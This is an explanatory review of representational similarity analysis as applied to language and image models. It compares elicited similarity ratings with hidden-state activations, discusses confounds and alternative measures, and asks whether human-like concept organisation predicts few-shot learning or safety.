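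In the forced-choice task, the model received one word and 16 candidates, and had to pick the two most similar or closely related to it. In the prompt's example, the word is "dog" and the answers are "cat" and "leash", from a list that also contains "violin" and "ceiling". Each word took 313 trials, enough for every other word to appear once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model received a word and produced five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per word.

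In both tasks, the researchers inferred the similarity of two words from the responses instead of asking for it directly. They counted the responses to each word, gave less weight to responses that were common across all words, and treated two words as similar if they led to the same responses. For example, cow and goat would count as similar if both led to "farm" and "milk".

To get the hidden states, the researchers put each word in four contexts: ordinary sentences from the web, a question asking what the word means, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. For the first context, they averaged the activations over 50 sentences. The activation patterns in such models all point in roughly the same direction, so at each layer they subtracted the average pattern before computing how similar the words were.

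The table gives Pearson correlations with the hidden-state similarities, averaged over models, layers and contexts. FastText is a set of fixed word vectors, like GloVe. The consensus is the average hidden-state similarity in the seven other models.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
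| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that forced choices account for a little under a fifth of the variation in hidden-state similarity. FastText accounts for considerably less, so the choices reflect more than general statistics about which words go together. The consensus accounts for about three times as much variation as forced choice does. Schiekiera and colleagues put forced choice at roughly 58% of the consensus figure because they compare the correlations themselves.

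The consensus result is a problem for attempts to map a closed model's internal representations by questioning it. Estimates of how one of these models organises nouns internally were better when based on the internal representations of the seven other models than when based on the model's own answers to 1.5 million questions. However, a closed model might differ more from these eight than they differ from one another.

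The internal similarity matrix also varied with the layer and the context. Forced choice correlated with the hidden states at 0.46 with either set of task instructions, 0.43 with the question about meaning, and 0.35 with ordinary sentences. The correlation peaked about 72% of the way through the layers with ordinary sentences and about 30% of the way through in the other three contexts. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.08 (Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences) to 0.55 (Gemma-2-9b with the forced-choice instructions). Anyone who claims that answers reveal a model's internal representation therefore has to specify the layer and the context.

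The researchers also compared each word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states with its nearest neighbours by forced choice. On average, one of the five closest words was the same in both, where chance would give an overlap of 0.1%. For the 200 closest words, the overlap was 29%, compared with 4% by chance.

### What the answers add

Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour helps predict its hidden-state similarities beyond the information from other models. They first predicted these hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the consensus, then added the similarities from the two tasks. They fitted the prediction on pairs from 4,000 of the words and tested it on pairs from the remaining 1,000.

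Without the behavioural data, the prediction explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding forced choice alone raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association alone raised it by 0.2. Adding both raised it by only 1.8 points, to 58.7%, so including free association alongside forced choice presumably made the predictions for new words slightly worse.

The gain is small and uneven. Roughly a quarter of the total comes from just one of the 32 combinations of model and context, Gemma-2-9b with ordinary sentences, where behaviour added 15.9 points. The gain from forced choice also shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers didn't subtract the average activation pattern, although it stayed positive for every model.

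Forced choices differ recognisably between models. A simple classifier was 99.96% accurate at identifying which of the eight models had produced a word's forced-choice similarities. Its accuracy was 58.7% for free association, and guessing would give 12.5%. But this doesn't show that the differences come from how the models represent words, because a model could also be recognisable by its answering habits, such as a preference for certain candidates.

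Both tasks produced about 630 responses per word, but free association did much worse because the models often repeated the same responses. They produced only about 22 different words on average for each word. In the forced-choice task, each candidate appeared only once for a given word, so the 626 picks were all different. Two words with 22 associates each often have none in common, which makes their measured similarity zero regardless of how the model represents them. The gap between the tasks was narrower for concrete words, such as animals and foods, than for abstract ones.

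By this reasoning, pairwise ratings should do well, since every pair gets its own number. But the high-scoring models in Turing RSA rated most cross-category pairs near zero, which loses information in a similar way. Gemma-2-9b was in both studies, so a researcher could collect its ratings of the 67 words and compare them with its hidden states during the same trials. Ogg and colleagues propose this kind of experiment and liken it to recording people's brain activity while they do a psychological task.

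Even a close match between a model's ratings and its activations would only be a correlation. To show that the ratings depend on particular activations, researchers would have to change those activations and check whether the ratings change too. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusions about what a network computes from its activations.

### When answers lag behind the hidden states

A model can organise words much as people do and still give poor answers. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models on 2,539 triplets of words. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers took a model's choice at a given layer to be the word whose hidden state was closer to that of the third. They also put the question directly to the instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training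 in following instructions.

The table shows how often each kind of choice agreed with the human majority in nine of the instruction-tuned models. The hidden-state figures are for each model's best layer. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time.

| Model | Hidden states | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
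| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 83% |

The hidden states match people about equally well at every model size, but the answers improve sharply as the models grow. The smallest Qwen model answered no better than chance, even though its hidden states matched the majority's choice four times out of five. The hidden states of the four OpenELM models agreed with the majority on 77% to 81% of the triplets, but almost none of the models' answers were in a usable form.

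Larger models also tend to score higher in Turing RSA. Linhardt and colleagues' results suggest that part of this trend could come from models getting better at the rating task, with little change in how they organise the words internally. Similarly, Llama-2-7b's low score on words is weak evidence that it organises them differently from us.

For the largest models in the table, the answers and the hidden states agree with people on about the same percentage of triplets. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that agreement in the hidden states may be an approximate upper limit on agreement in the answers. But even equal percentages don't show that the answers come from the hidden-state similarities. Llama-3.1-8B agrees with people on 82% of triplets by either method. If the 18% where its answers differ from people's choices didn't overlap with the 18% where its hidden states do, the two methods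 would disagree with each other on 36% of all triplets. The comparison also slightly favors the hidden states, because the researchers used the same human choices to pick each model's best layer.

Instruction tuning changed the hidden states as well as the answers. In the Qwen models, agreement at the best layer rose from 66–67% to 78–80%. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but the hidden states of every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". This may be because the hidden states reflected how similar a rat is to a cat, while people judged how closely the words are related.

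### Ratings and activations for numbers

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* also compares its pairwise ratings with a model's activations. The ratings reflected both the size and the spelling of the numbers. The prompt asks how similar two numbers are, without telling the model to imitate a participant. The researchers used Levenshtein distance for spelling. For size, they used, in effect, 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart while 800 and 900 are only 0.11 apart.

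On average across six models, size alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings and spelling alone explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, which is less than the sum because numbers close in size often share digits.

The researchers then fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8b's activations at the end of the prompt, just before the rating. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity. One probe was fitted to predict distance in size and another to predict Levenshtein distance. On 250,000 pairs, the first probe's output correlated at 0.917 with distance in size, and the second's correlated at 0.650 with Levenshtein distance. The activations therefore contained both kinds of information, as the ratings had suggested.

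Each probe's output also correlated with the distance the other probe was meant to predict, at 0.393 for the size probe and 0.527 for the spelling probe. The researchers take this as a sign that the model mixes size and spelling, though the overlap between the two distances would produce some of the correlation anyway.

This supports the step from ratings to internal structure better than the forced-choice results do, but only for one model and a very simple kind of item. The probes read the activations just before the answer, so they may have picked up something that the model computed for this question and doesn't use elsewhere. The spelling component is some evidence against the idea that the model was only predicting human answers, since people comparing 199 with 899 would presumably think mainly of the amounts. The study can't confirm this because it compares the ratings with formulas,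 not with human ratings.

### Does the structure survive a change of task?

If a model has one stable organisation of concepts, different tasks should uncover roughly the same structure. Siddharth Suresh and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. Participants and models listed features, chose between words, and rated pairs of words for similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 30 words, half were tools and half were reptiles or amphibians. The researchers made a map of the words from each task, rotated and rescaled the maps to fit one another, and measured how much of the variation in one map another could explain.

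People's three maps explained 72% to 96% of the variation in one another, even though the features came from Belgian students working in Dutch and the choices and ratings came from online workers in the United States. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the maps from features and choices shared 72% of their variation, but the map from ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. The table shows how much of the variation in each human map GPT-3's maps explained.

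| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choosing between words | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Most of the inconsistency comes from the rating task, which Turing RSA relies on. GPT-3's other two maps fit each other as well as people's choices and ratings do, at 72% in both cases.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual core that stays much the same from task to task. They argue that a language model may lack one because it computes its vector for each word from the surrounding text. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at giving ratings, much as the small Qwen and Llama models were bad at answering questions about triplets. Later GPT models seem to have become much better at it, since GPT-4o scored far higher than GPT-3.5 in Turing RSA. The choice of words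 also makes the human result less impressive, since two of the three human maps mostly just separated tools from reptiles.

The researchers also had some models reason step by step before answering. This brought the models' maps closer to people's, but only some of them became more consistent across tasks, and none were nearly as consistent as people.

Two tasks can also give different results because they measure differently. Forced choice and free association disagreed in the experiment by Schiekiera and colleagues, but one task had 626 different responses per word and the other had 22, so the results would probably have differed even if the models had stable internal representations.

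Newer models' ratings still depend on the wording of the prompt. In the number study, the researchers wrote int() around each number in one version of the prompt and str() in another. In programming, these mark a value as a whole number or as a string of characters. Spelling alone explained 16% of the variation in the ratings with int() and 31% with str(). The models may still have a stable concept of number, since people also change what they compare when the context changes.

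The study also included a practical task with the same kind of item. The model needs a compound at a concentration of 785 parts per million and has to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The second is closer, but the first shares more digits with the target. With three-digit numbers, GPT-4o picked the wrong tube 0.02% of the time and Llama-3.1-70b 11.38% of the time. From the ratings alone, one would expect GPT-4o to make more of these errors, because spelling by itself explained about 36% of the variation in its ratings and 11% in Llama-3.1-70b's. GPT-4o presumably relied on spelling only when the question allowed it.

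## When does a high score mislead?

A high score misleads when a much simpler model would have scored just as well. In the example with a cow, a goat, a phone and a stove, the model gave each of the six pairs its own rating and scored 0.771 when compared with people. Suppose another model only distinguishes animals from devices. It gives cow–goat and phone–stove the same low dissimilarity, and the four mixed pairs the same high one. This model scores 0.828, which is higher than the first model's score.

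With ties, r_s is the Pearson correlation between the ranks. The two low pairs share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the four mixed pairs each get 4.5. The table shows how far each rank is from the average rank, 3.5.

| Pair | People | Category-only model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow–goat | −2.5 | −2 | 5 |
| phone–stove | −1.5 | −2 | 3 |
| cow–stove | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| goat–stove | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
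| cow–phone | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| goat–phone | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The products sum to 12. The squares sum to 17.5 for people and 12 for the model, so

r_s = 12/√(17.5 × 12) = 0.828.

The finer-grained model scores lower because it ranked the mixed pairs and got part of the order wrong, while the category-only model left them tied. Under ρ_a, which favors ties less, the category-only model scores 0.686 and the finer-grained model still scores 0.771.

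If the human ratings have no ties, a category-only model can score at most about √(3p(1 − p)) on a long list, where p is the share of pairs that fall within a category. For the 67 Turing RSA words, p is 556/2,211, or about 0.25, so the maximum is about 0.75, slightly above GPT-4o's score of 0.740. The category-only model's actual score is presumably lower, because it would reach the maximum only if people rated every same-category pair as closer than every cross-category pair. Anyone with the human matrix and a list of the categories could compute the actual score.

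### Controls for simple explanations

One control is to score pairs within categories and pairs between categories separately. On the four mixed pairs alone, the finer-grained model scores 0.2, and the category-only model has no score because it rates them all as equally similar. The best Turing RSA models do well on both kinds of pair, so their representations must capture more than the four categories. But a coarse distinction can also inflate the score within a category. The category of humans and body parts contains both "chef" and "ear", and a model that only separated whole people from parts of people would get some credit within it.

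Partial correlation is another control. The finer-grained model's matrix also correlates with the category-only matrix at 0.828. Holding the category-only matrix constant, its agreement with people is

(0.771 − 0.828²)/(1 − 0.828²) = 0.27.

Most of the 0.771 therefore came from the split between animals and devices. The test is harsh, because people also make that distinction and the model should get some credit for matching them. It also controls only for explanations the researcher has thought of.

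No analysis of the data can separate two explanations that group the items in the same way. Cows and goats live on farms, while phones and stoves are found in homes, so a model that sorts them by place would produce exactly the same matrix as one that sorts them by category, and would get the same score of 0.828. The remedy is to choose items that the explanations would group differently. With monkey, goat, banana and grass, a model that sorts by category puts the monkey with the goat, while one that sorts by who eats what puts the monkey with the banana. Their matrices correlate at −0.5, so people's ratings can't agree closely with both.

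*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the general principle that data agreeing with a claim are evidence for it only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. The test with farm animals and household devices can't distinguish a model that sorts by kind from one that sorts by place, so a high score on it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### A single pixel can imitate a brain

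Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the same problem affects real comparisons between neural networks and brains. They attribute it to a second-order confound, in which the items differ on two features and the distances between items on one feature match the distances on the other. If the glossy objects in a set of pictures also have similar shapes, a system that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape will have similar matrices. They call this false match a mimic effect. When the score between two unchanged systems rises or falls with the choice of items, they call it a modulation effect.

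A simple simulation shows that two systems can measure similarity differently and still get a high score, and that the score depends on which items are tested. Each item is a point with two coordinates. One system bases similarity on the straight-line distance between two points, and the other on the angle between them from the origin. Birds and bicycles form two clusters, one centred at (1, 8) and the other at (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the clusters and their similarity matrices correlate highly. Dogs and aeroplanes also form two clusters, one centred at (1, 1) and the other at (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the distance-based system separates the clusters and the correlation is low.

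The next simulation used VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and pictures from ten categories. The researchers trained one copy of the network on ordinary pictures. They trained other copies on pictures with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on it.

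In one version, the researchers chose the pixel's ten positions so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's dissimilarities between the categories. On pictures with the pixel, the score between the network that relied on the pixel and the ordinary network came close to the noise ceiling. The score was much lower when the positions followed some other pattern.

Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories, and enlarged the pixel to a small white patch. A network that relied on a well-placed patch matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on natural images did. The main comparison used only 28 pairs of categories, but the full matrices gave qualitatively similar results.

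So far the researchers had built the confound by copying the matrix they wanted to match. A confound that nobody had designed might not fit so well, and their last experiment partly addresses this doubt. They took the 92 pictures from the 2008 monkey study and placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were close together, and within that group, pixels for faces were close together. The resulting network matched human brain activity as well as an ordinary network did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. In effect, this is the category-only model again, compared with brain activity instead of the six ratings.

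Colour, texture and shape all tend to follow category hierarchies, since dogs look more like cats than like ships in most respects. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high scores are probable as well as possible. That goes further than their evidence, because they acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a confound affected any published result. Finding one in natural photographs would be hard because they differ in so many ways at once.

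This criticism applies to elicited ratings as much as to activations. None of the experiments used ratings, but a chatbot could rate words by how often they occur together while people rate them by shared properties. The two sets of ratings would agree wherever things of the same kind also appear in the same sentences. The Turing RSA results show the modulation effect, with AlexNet scoring much higher on the photographs than on the grey-background pictures, although both sets show the same kinds of object.

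### How RSA's defenders reply

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped to develop RSA, and Jörn Diedrichsen have defended the loss of detail as useful, because later stages of processing can read information from the distances between patterns, whichever neurons carry it. Dujmović and colleagues accept this for neurons, but object that RSA also discards information about which features of the stimulus produced the distances. A psychologist needs that information to find out whether people recognise objects by shape or by gloss.

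A more radical defence is what philosophers call holism, the view that a representation consists of its relations to other representations. If holism is right, two systems with the same matrix have the same representations by definition, and the pixel-reading network isn't a counterexample. This defence works better against the mimic effect than against the modulation effect. Even a holist has to explain why two systems would represent the world alike when shown birds and bicycles but differently when shown dogs and aeroplanes.

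Other replies answer a broader criticism that Bowers and colleagues made of neural networks as models of human vision. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes such networks as a language for expressing hypotheses. On this view, one network's failure counts against that network, not the whole approach. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) rejects both the exaggerated claims for these networks and the pessimism of their critics, noting that the networks change quickly and that current limitations are often overcome. Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the ambiguity of a high RSA score.

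The two sides disagree less about method than this suggests. Dujmović and colleagues say their results do not discredit RSA itself, and they recommend using it to compare observed matrices with matrices built from explicit hypotheses, such as one based on brightness alone. They also recommend more varied items, experiments that change one feature at a time, and "controversial stimuli", which researchers choose because the models make different predictions about them. Tal Golan, the first author of one of the replies to Bowers, helped develop those stimuli.

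More varied items would also address a warning from Tijl Grootswagers and Amanda Robinson in 2021 that too many papers were testing new methods on the same few sets of stimuli and brain recordings, so the literature would overfit to them. A result can hold across many studies and still depend on the quirks of one set of pictures. Turing RSA has this problem in part, since its grey-background pictures come from the 2008 monkey study. The photographs from THINGS are a useful second set, but they show the same 55 kinds of object. A new list of objects would be a stronger test, for both ratings and activations.

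### When one feature drowns out another

Matrices can also mislead when the items contain no confound. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to compute two features of a 32-digit binary string. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. Each feature had its own output, so neither was more useful than the other, and the networks learned both perfectly. Yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

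The network represented the hard feature only weakly but still used it. When the researchers shifted the activations along the direction that carried this feature, they could flip the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy feature.

The imbalance shrank when the researchers taught the hard feature first, so part of it came from the order of learning. The direction of the bias can also vary between architectures. In one image task, plain convolutional networks represented colour more strongly than shape, while residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, did the opposite.

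Distances between activation patterns depend mostly on the features that vary most, so one strong feature can dominate the whole distance matrix. In an invented example, four items cover every combination of an easy and a hard feature. Networks A and B can output both features, but A's activations differ by 3 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one, while B's differ by 1 and 3. Network C represents only the easy feature, with a difference of 3.

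| The two items differ in | Number of pairs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The easy feature only | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Both features | 2 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3 |

A scores 0.50 against B, which performs the same task, and 0.87 against C, which can't perform half of it. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in trained networks, where two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made no qualitative difference.

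This finding is about variance in a layer, so it applies only to activations. Something similar can happen with ratings, since a model can have information about a feature but give it little weight when rating a pair, as GPT-4o did with the hue of rocks. But that weight is part of the behaviour that Turing RSA is meant to measure, whereas variance in a layer may be a by-product of training that makes no difference to what the network does.

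### The same answers from different matrices

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a stronger result for a very simple kind of network. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by a second table, W₂, to get the output:

y = W₂W₁x.

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output for every input unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. If the columns of X are the inputs, the table of similarities between hidden patterns changes from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X, which is generally a different table unless Q only rotates or reflects the patterns. For example, doubling the weights into one hidden unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output, but it makes that unit count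 for more in the distances between patterns.

A network's hidden activations can vary so much without affecting its task performance that Braun and colleagues could arrange those for a set of items into the shape of an elephant. They then let networks drift at random among solutions that fit the training data equally well. For solutions with few constraints, RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

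Some solutions do have a fixed similarity matrix. One kind minimizes the total size of the weights, and another keeps the hidden activations and the output weights small. These two kinds have different matrices, so two networks that compute the same function can still get less than a perfect score.

Resistance to noise in the weights requires a solution with a fixed similarity matrix, but good performance on new inputs and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may also favour small weights, which would make real networks less arbitrary than the elephant example would imply. They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set, although they had to search for that arrangement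 deliberately.

This criticism applies only to RSA on activations. Turing RSA compares similarity ratings, so two networks that give the same answer to every prompt get the same score. For the same reason, it can't detect differences in the hidden layers that don't affect the output.

Hidden activity can also make a score misleadingly low. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that a network can contain a copy of another network's solution along with a great deal of activity unrelated to the task, which can bring the RSA score between the two arbitrarily close to zero.

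### Which dimensions lie behind the score?

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, argue that a single number shows how closely two systems agree but not which properties they agree about, so they looked for the properties directly. They used 4.7 million human choices in the odd-one-out task and computed 20 million choices for the network, again VGG-16, from the activations in its second-to-last layer. In each triplet, they treated the two images with the most similar activations as the pair and the third as the odd one out.

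They then fitted an embedding to each set of choices, which took 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Many dimensions in both sets were easy to interpret, such as food or roundness. Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic (about what a thing is), mainly visual (about how it looks) or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network and four other networks had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. A separate check with a text embedding showed a similar visual bias, so the raters' opinions can't fully explain the difference.

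People and a network can both group a lime with a cucumber, but for different reasons. People may group them because both are food, and the network because both are green. Their choices match if the food items in the set are also the green ones. A ripe tomato would distinguish the two groupings, since it is food but isn't green.

These choices came from activations, but the general point also applies to elicited ratings. Du and colleagues fitted the same kind of embedding to chat models' answers and found a difference in the other direction, where humans had dimensions for colour and shape that the models lacked. People seem to sort more by meaning than an image-recognition network does and more by appearance than those chat models do, but a table of alignment scores would not show either difference.

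### Would another measure do better?

Researchers have several alternatives to RSA for comparing activations. Let X and Y be matrices of two systems' activations, with one row per item, one column per unit, and each column's average subtracted.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inner products between items, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and measures how closely the two tables line up:

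CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²).

It resembles RSA but uses the sizes of the entries instead of their ranks. Procrustes distance first scales X and Y to the same overall size, then rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

d = min ‖X − YT‖, where T is a rotation or reflection.

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and 1 − d is the similarity score. Linear prediction is more permissive because M can be any table of weights. It fits M to make XM close to Y, with a penalty on large weights, and then correlates the predicted activations with the real ones for items not used in the fit.

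Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested which measures track behaviour. They used 19 vision networks, some untrained, and 20 sets of images. They trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and recorded which images the classifier got right and which categories it confused. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar activations also behaved similarly. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between similarity in activations and similarity in behaviour. The other columns give each measure's scores for the invented networks A, B and C, where a good measure should put A closer to B than to C.

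| Measure | A and B (same features) | A and C (C lacks one) | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Procrustes (1 − d) | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Linear prediction | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

(The figures for linear prediction in the invented example average both directions, with no noise or penalty, and count a unit that can't be predicted as zero. Bo and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation for RSA instead of Spearman's.)

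Linear prediction is the only measure that gets the invented example right, even though it tracks behaviour worst in the real networks. It can amplify a faint feature as much as necessary, so it doesn't matter how strongly each network represents the hard feature. But this flexibility can also produce high scores for matches that mean little. For example, Bo and colleagues report that trained networks could predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores.

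Bo and colleagues' ranking of the measures is useful evidence but has limits. They measured each network's behaviour through a linear classifier that they added to it, and a different way of reading the activations might favour a different measure. The correlations may also depend heavily on the untrained networks, which behave differently from all the others. A measure that mainly separated trained networks from untrained ones would score fairly well, much as the category-only model does with animals and devices. The researchers accept that they tested mainly coarse differences of this kind.

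Confounds can affect linear prediction too. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined how well networks predicted the monkey recordings in Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark. A good part of the score came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects.

Flexible fitting can pick out the wrong model even when the right one is among the candidates. In an abstract in CCN's conference programme *Representational Alignment* (2025), Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan describe fitting 20 networks to 4.2 million human odd-one-out choices. They used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial choices, then tested how well all 20 predicted them. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best, but sometimes another did better, even with large amounts of data. *Model-Behavior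 Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that the errors were systematic, with one image network repeatedly ranking first instead of the true source.

A possible compromise is to use the strictest kind of mapping that can still translate one animal's brain responses into another's, as Imran Thobani and colleagues propose in the same CCN programme. Under that mapping, a model should fit an animal's responses about as well as a second animal's responses do.

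The danger of flexible fitting also applies to behavioural data, since Avitan and Golan's data were choices. It doesn't affect the main Turing RSA scores, because those compare the ratings directly and fit no weights. CKA, Procrustes distance and linear prediction need coordinates for each item, or at least a table of inner products, and similarity ratings provide neither. Researchers can first use the ratings to place the items on a map, as Sanders and colleagues did with rocks, and then rotate one map to fit another. This would show whether a model's score depends on the choice of measure, but it wouldn't remove a confound in the items.

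## Does a high score say anything about values or safety?

A high alignment score is only weak evidence that a model will act as people want. It shows that the model relates concepts much as people do, but not what the model uses them for. Someone who thinks that the score bears on safety could argue as follows:

1. A system that organises concepts as people do will generalise from examples as people do.
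2. A system that generalises as people do will learn human values from fewer examples and apply them better to new cases.
3. A system with a high score is therefore more likely to behave safely.

The evidence about generalisation is fairly good, at least for image models, but the evidence about learning values is weaker. The conclusion about safety also depends on the system's goals, which the score doesn't measure.

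### Does alignment help models learn from few examples?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the same materials, but the alchemist would learn little because he thinks about them so differently.

They turn this idea into a calculation. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to b than to c?" If the two organise objects identically, each answer gives the student one bit of information. If they disagree on a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer gives only

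C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers.

| Comparisons on which teacher and student agree | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can learn quickly by reversing every answer, if they know to do so. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models with very high or very low alignment learn well and those in between learn badly.

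Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for the U-shaped relationship in 491 image-recognition models, using over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The best-aligned models were the best at learning new categories from a few examples, and the worst-aligned models did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the models had to recognise unusual pictures. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, chosen by their Spearman alignment with people.

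| Pictures | Highest alignment | Nearest the average | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that most models get wrong (ImageNet-A) | 46.8% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 53.8% | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 40.4% | 28.0% | 33.9% |

Groups of five are small, and the effect across all 491 models is more modest. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. For the three sets of unusual pictures, after adjusting for the models' ordinary accuracy, the correlations with a U-shaped version of the Spearman score were only about 0.15 to 0.16.

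The U in the data also differs from the one in the theory. The calculation puts the lowest point where teacher and student agree half the time, but the analysis puts it at the average model's score. A model with a below-average score may still agree with people more than half the time, and the theory doesn't explain why such a model would learn well. Some low-scoring models may have other strengths. For example, all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment but were good at few-shot learning.

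Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They also found that the relationship weakened as the task became less like the pictures used to measure alignment, from photographs of everyday objects, to greyscale pictures of clothing, to handwritten digits. A score based on pictures of cows and stoves is probably an even weaker guide to how a model will handle questions about theft or consent.

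### Training models to match people

Correlations can't show that alignment causes better generalisation, because something else, such as more training data, could improve both. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by making image models more human-like and measuring how their performance changed.

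The researchers started with human odd-one-out choices from the THINGS database, which cover only a few thousand images. Powerful models trained directly on so few images overfit and forget many of their earlier skills, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025). They therefore froze a large image model and fitted a small adapter to the human choices. They used this adapted model as a teacher to label millions of new triplets drawn from a million other images, then trained other models (the students) on the labels.

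For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability p that each of the three pairs is the most alike, and the student gives its own probability q. Training minimises

Σ p log(p/q) + λ × (squared change in the student's weights).

The first term, averaged over the triplets, is zero when the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly, including its uncertainty. The second term keeps the student's weights close to their original values, to preserve what it learned in earlier training.

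The students became much more human-like. Before this training, they agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of triplets from broadly different categories, and afterwards on 66% to 69%. Guessing would give 33%. They also became less certain about the triplets that took people longer to answer. One model had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and after training it placed them near other animals.

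The students also generalised better. Their accuracy at recognising new categories from one example each improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the models' alignment themselves. But the students also learned from a large teacher model, which may help with or without human data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that models trained by a teacher tended to have both higher alignment and better few-shot learning. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned model with an unaligned control, and every participant agreed more with the aligned one when the two models differed. But that comparison measured agreement with people, not accuracy on new tasks.

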